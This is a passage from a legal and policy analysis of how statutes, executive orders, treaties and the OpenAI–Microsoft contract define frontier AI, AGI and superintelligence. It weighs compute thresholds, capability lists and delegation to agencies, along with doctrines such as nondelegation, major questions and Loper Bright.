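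The version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed in May 2024 combined a compute threshold with a capability test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks. The capability test would have kept the threshold from going out of date, but developers would have had to forecast their models' scores before training. Companies can often predict roughly how much a larger model will improve on average, but they are worse at predicting particular skills, so two careful companies might have reached different answers about similar models. The state assembly later removed the capability test.

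Timing explains less about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's use of compute, because the bill's main penalty is for releasing a system without cooperating with the testing program, and by then officials could test the finished model. The senators probably chose compute because the Department of Energy needs a way to decide which models to test.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA designates models based on a classified test of their cyber abilities, with no compute threshold. This works because the government asks for voluntary access shortly before release, so nobody has to decide whether the order covers a model that a company is still planning.

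### Proving an ability

Officials who enforce a law have to prove that a system meets the law's definition, which is easier when the definition names one ability than when it requires general intelligence. For example, to test whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, they can give one group of volunteers the model and internet access, and another group only internet access. Both groups then attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. If the first group does much better, the model probably helps.

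President Biden's 2023 executive order described this ability in a way that suits such an experiment. One of its examples of a dangerous ability was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use weapons. Under this wording, testers would recruit non-experts and compare what they can do with and without the model. The state laws' phrase "expert-level assistance" doesn't specify whom to recruit or what to compare their results with.

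General intelligence has no comparable test. Gary Lea, a researcher in AI regulation, wrote in *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2015) that regulators who test and certify systems must divide intelligence into many smaller abilities, but that this may conflict with any definition based on general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten components and had to choose a weight for each. In a trial, each side would argue for the weights that helped its case.

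Scholars can use broader definitions because they don't have to prove anything about a particular system. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes superintelligence as AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". It discusses how such agents might use contracts and courts, and even help write laws, without specifying which systems qualify. In 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed the terms researchers use for advanced AI and grouped definitions by the form a system takes, the route to building it, its effects on society or its critical abilities. Definitions based on critical abilities are the most useful to a regulator who has to run a test.

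A definition that names an ability can still cover too much. Schuett rates capability-based definitions as precise because a system often either has an ability or lacks it. But he acknowledges that a rule about machines that physically handle objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. His definition of recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", would cover a chess program that gets better by playing against itself. He therefore recommends combining several elements, such as a system's use and the technique behind it. Several of the bills and laws do something similar. SB 53, for instance, requires a model to be general as well as large.

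*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would limit training compute, avoids the problem of proof in another way. It defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive abilities so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, but the treaty also directs officials to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and breaks its limits is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove that the developer lacked authorization and broke the limits.

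An American criminal court couldn't use that assumption in the same way, because prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime and a judge can't order the jury to presume one. Congress could get the same result by making it a crime to exceed the compute limit without permission. Superintelligence would then be the reason for the law, but prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a system was superintelligent.

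### Letting an agency move the threshold

A threshold that made sense in 2023 may be badly out of date by 2028, and amending a statute is slow. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that agencies have more technical expertise than Congress and can usually revise rules faster. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. Congress can get some of the advantages of both by writing a broad definition and letting an agency fill in the details.

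Biden's order described dangerous models in general terms and left the technical threshold to an agency, with 10^26 operations as a placeholder. The final version of SB 1047 would have given an agency less freedom. From 2027 the agency could have changed the compute figures but not the rest of the definition, which included a minimum training cost of $100 million.

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much Congress can leave to an agency. Because only Congress can make laws, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely found that a statute fails this test. In 1991 it upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, with prison for people who made them. Congress created this power because chemists were inventing variants faster than the ordinary procedure could ban them. AI developers also change their products quickly, so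 the case would be a useful precedent for a law that let an official add dangerous abilities to a list for a limited time, under stated conditions.

The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle. Under this doctrine, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorized it. LawAI warns that an agency's definition of "frontier AI" could plausibly raise a major question in some contexts. An agency that used a general consumer protection law to ban the training of large models would be at serious risk of losing in court. Its case would be much stronger if Congress had passed a law about large models and told the agency to set the threshold.

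The third limit comes from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. For forty years, judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a rule called *Chevron* deference. *Loper Bright* ended that rule, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for drafters from Aspen Digital, concludes that lawmakers must get definitions right in the text and "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies."

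In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognized that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

After *Loper Bright*, leaving a term vague for an agency to define is a poor strategy, but Congress can still defer to the agency explicitly. Suppose Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it, and a new department decided that the ban covered systems that match people but don't surpass them. A court could consider the department's arguments and still adopt a different meaning. If Congress had instead banned "systems that the Secretary designates by rule" and listed the risks the Secretary must consider, the court would ask whether the Secretary had followed those instructions.

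The FRONTIER Act explicitly tells an under secretary of commerce to revise its thresholds. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would instead require Congress to approve a new definition from the Secretary of Energy.

*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies and statutes, so it doesn't explain what the states did. LawAI's commentary on how agencies update definitions describes worries that an agency might stretch a law beyond what legislators intended or lack the knowledge to update it well. LawAI suggests regular reviews, set procedures and limits on which changes an agency may make. California adopted regular reviews but left the decisions to its legislature.

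Under European law, a delegated act can change only the "non-essential" elements of a law, which probably include the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but not its comparison between models.

### Politics and habit

A neutral term like "frontier model" may also attract votes that "superintelligence" would lose. Some evidence for political motives is direct. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the California assembly amended SB 1047 repeatedly after critics argued that it would stifle innovation. The definition lost its test of expected performance, which could have covered cheap but capable models as training became more efficient, and gained the cost threshold, which protected developers with smaller budgets. Pressure from critics helped shape the definition, but the dispute was over which companies it covered and had little to do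 with the term AGI.

Compute thresholds also let legislators reassure companies that a law isn't aimed at them. Adams and colleagues write that the EU's approach was "meant to capture specific major AI companies" through devices such as compute thresholds. Scott Franklin similarly described the FRONTIER Act's target as a "handful of companies". A legislator can tell a local software firm that 10^26 operations is far beyond its budget, which would be more reassuring than saying its product isn't "generally intelligent".

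It is much harder to show that drafters avoided "AGI" because they feared ridicule. Congress took AGI out of the name of the Pentagon's steering committee, which would fit that fear, but it kept AGI in the committee's duties and doesn't appear to have explained the change. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws don't seem to have said publicly that they rejected the term for this reason. They may never have considered using it, since their laws deal with risks that a model could pose without being an AGI.

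The bills' record is weak evidence too. None of the bills that define superintelligence has passed, while three states have enacted laws on frontier models. But the Sanders–Casar bill would also impose prison sentences and halt much of the industry, which is enough to explain why it hasn't passed. Hawley and Blumenthal come from different parties, so the word "superintelligence" doesn't prevent bipartisan sponsorship.

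Politicians sometimes keep a striking word for publicity and define what a law covers by other means. Schuett called the term "AI" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act an "empty shell", because lists of techniques and high-risk uses mostly determined what the proposal covered. He presumed that the Commission kept the term for communication. "Superintelligence" has a similar role in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The duty to create an AGI committee may also have been partly for show. Basumallik and colleagues observe that such committees sometimes do more to signal Congress's interest than to prompt serious action.

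Habit influences these choices more than people usually recognize. Adams and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and other drafters and examined the texts themselves. They found that drafters often reused whole definitions, even in laws with quite different goals, and that few people could see what assumptions came with the wording. The figure of 10^26, for example, went from Biden's order into SB 1047, three state laws, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. The order also covered models that could be "easily modified" to make them dangerous, and both superintelligence bills later used nearly the same phrase. Drafters who copy a threshold may have good reasons for choosing it, but the copying alone doesn't show what those reasons are.

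### What compute thresholds miss

Critics usually object that compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. A newer objection is that the thresholds leave out inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Astra, for example, did far better in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup when it used more effort, with no additional training.

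*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds don't cover inference, the computing a model uses to produce answers. In its example, a model that would need 10^26 training operations to do a task in one pass might need only 10^24 if it could use much more computing on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a tenfold reduction would take a model from the American threshold of 10^26 to the European one of 10^25.

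*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to stay below a compute threshold: using more compute at inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model that someone has already trained. A law can address some of these by counting the compute used for every component, but a company may not know how much went into a model it downloaded.

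*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any compute measure meant to reflect performance should include inference. But customers often choose how much inference to buy, so the same model could fall below the threshold for a student who asks it quick questions and above it for a bank that lets it reason all night. A drafter could count the most inference that the developer allows for a single task. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, though, because its developer can't control how long people run it.

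Critics also object that compute is a poor measure of risk. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Cohere builds language models and has an interest in lighter rules, but defenders of thresholds largely accept the point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy", further from risk than a model's abilities are, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly.

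Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that compute should only be a first filter before testing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that such a filter spares small companies and academics. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* would base release rules on the test results. This is a convincing defense of the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program and the AI Act's rebuttable presumption. It is a weaker defense of the Sanders–Casar pause, which would stop work above 10^25 operations before any evaluation. It also doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would have to test.

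One remedy is to adjust the compute count for better methods. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which gives more weight to operations that a developer uses more efficiently. But an official would then have to estimate the value of a company's secret training methods, and much of the appeal of compute is that people can count it without making such estimates.

Other countable thresholds have the same weakness. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. As Basumallik and colleagues note, some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The rule would cover a popular tool for writing memos but could miss a very capable system that a small team uses to plan cyberattacks.

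### What lists and deferral cost

A capability list can omit an ability that nobody foresaw. A drafter in 2015 might have listed hacking and weapons design but missed the ability of hundreds of AI agents to coordinate an attack. Drafters can fix this by making the list open-ended with words like "such as", as Biden's order and the House security bill do. An open-ended list works well when the NSA is giving advice. In a criminal law, it would bring back the problem of fair notice, because a developer could go to prison for building an ability that wasn't on the list. A criminal law would do better with a closed list that an official can add to after public notice, much as the Attorney General can with new drugs.

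Capability lists also tend to take effect late. By the time a test finds that a model can help make a pathogen, the model already exists and someone may have copied it. Officials can reduce this risk by testing during training and setting the legal threshold somewhat below the capability level they fear.

Deferral offers a faster procedure, but it fails if the agency never acts. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule under Biden's order but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Commission has had the power to revise the 10^25 threshold since the AI Act became law but had not used it by July 2026, though it may have had good reasons.

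Under SB 1047, if the agency had missed its 2027 deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted, so delay would not have left the law without a definition. But those figures might have been the ones that needed changing. LawAI (2025) told a California working group on frontier AI models that a good definition should track risk, be clear, resist evasion and be flexible. Those aims conflict, since an agency free to close every loophole can also surprise a company that has followed the rules.

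Frequent revision by several governments creates another problem. The Center for Data Innovation warns that legal definitions of frontier models may diverge over time. A developer might then have to check a new model against different thresholds under EU, California and US federal law. Companies currently avoid this within the United States because drafters tend to copy the 10^26 threshold.

Definitions that compare AI with people hardly age, an advantage drafters give up when they choose another approach. Schuett found that definitions of AI, many of which refer to human intelligence, do badly on precision but well on flexibility, and that some have lasted for decades. A definition of superintelligence from 2014 still describes what worries people in 2026, but a compute threshold from the same year would be useless now.

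### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same choices in a private contract. Their 2019 partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract's definition of AGI is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's charter.

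Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces what happened next.

| Date | How the companies would identify AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | Can also generate about $100 billion for early investors | Microsoft's commercial rights |
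| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and some research rights |
| April 2026 | The announcement doesn't mention AGI | Nothing in the announced terms |

The 2023 figure comes from documents that The Information obtained. According to The Decoder, it supplemented the comparison with human workers. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported wording refers to systems with the "ability" to generate them. OpenAI could have argued that a new model had that ability years before it earned the money, while Microsoft could have insisted on the earnings as proof. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

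The companies turned to deferral in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. But the panel would still have had to choose which work was economically valuable and which people to compare the system with, and the announcement didn't say how.

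The same agreement left much less dependent on the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before AGI was declared, compute thresholds would apply to its models. The agreement combined a human comparison, expert judgment, compute and fixed dates.

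In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for identifying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause is dead. That is very likely right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't expressly say that the companies deleted the definition.

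OpenAI said the amendment was meant to provide "long-term clarity", which is unusually direct evidence that uncertainty about AGI had become a problem for the people relying on the term. When Greg Brockman suggested in September that AGI had arrived, his remark no longer seemed to threaten Microsoft's income. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with years of payments at stake.

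The companies finally chose a date to settle how long one would pay the other, but legislators can't use a date to identify a dangerous model. They can still follow the companies' earlier step and make less depend on the hardest judgment. For example, Congress could base testing duties on compute and release conditions on particular abilities, and ask an expert panel about superintelligence only when it needed advice.
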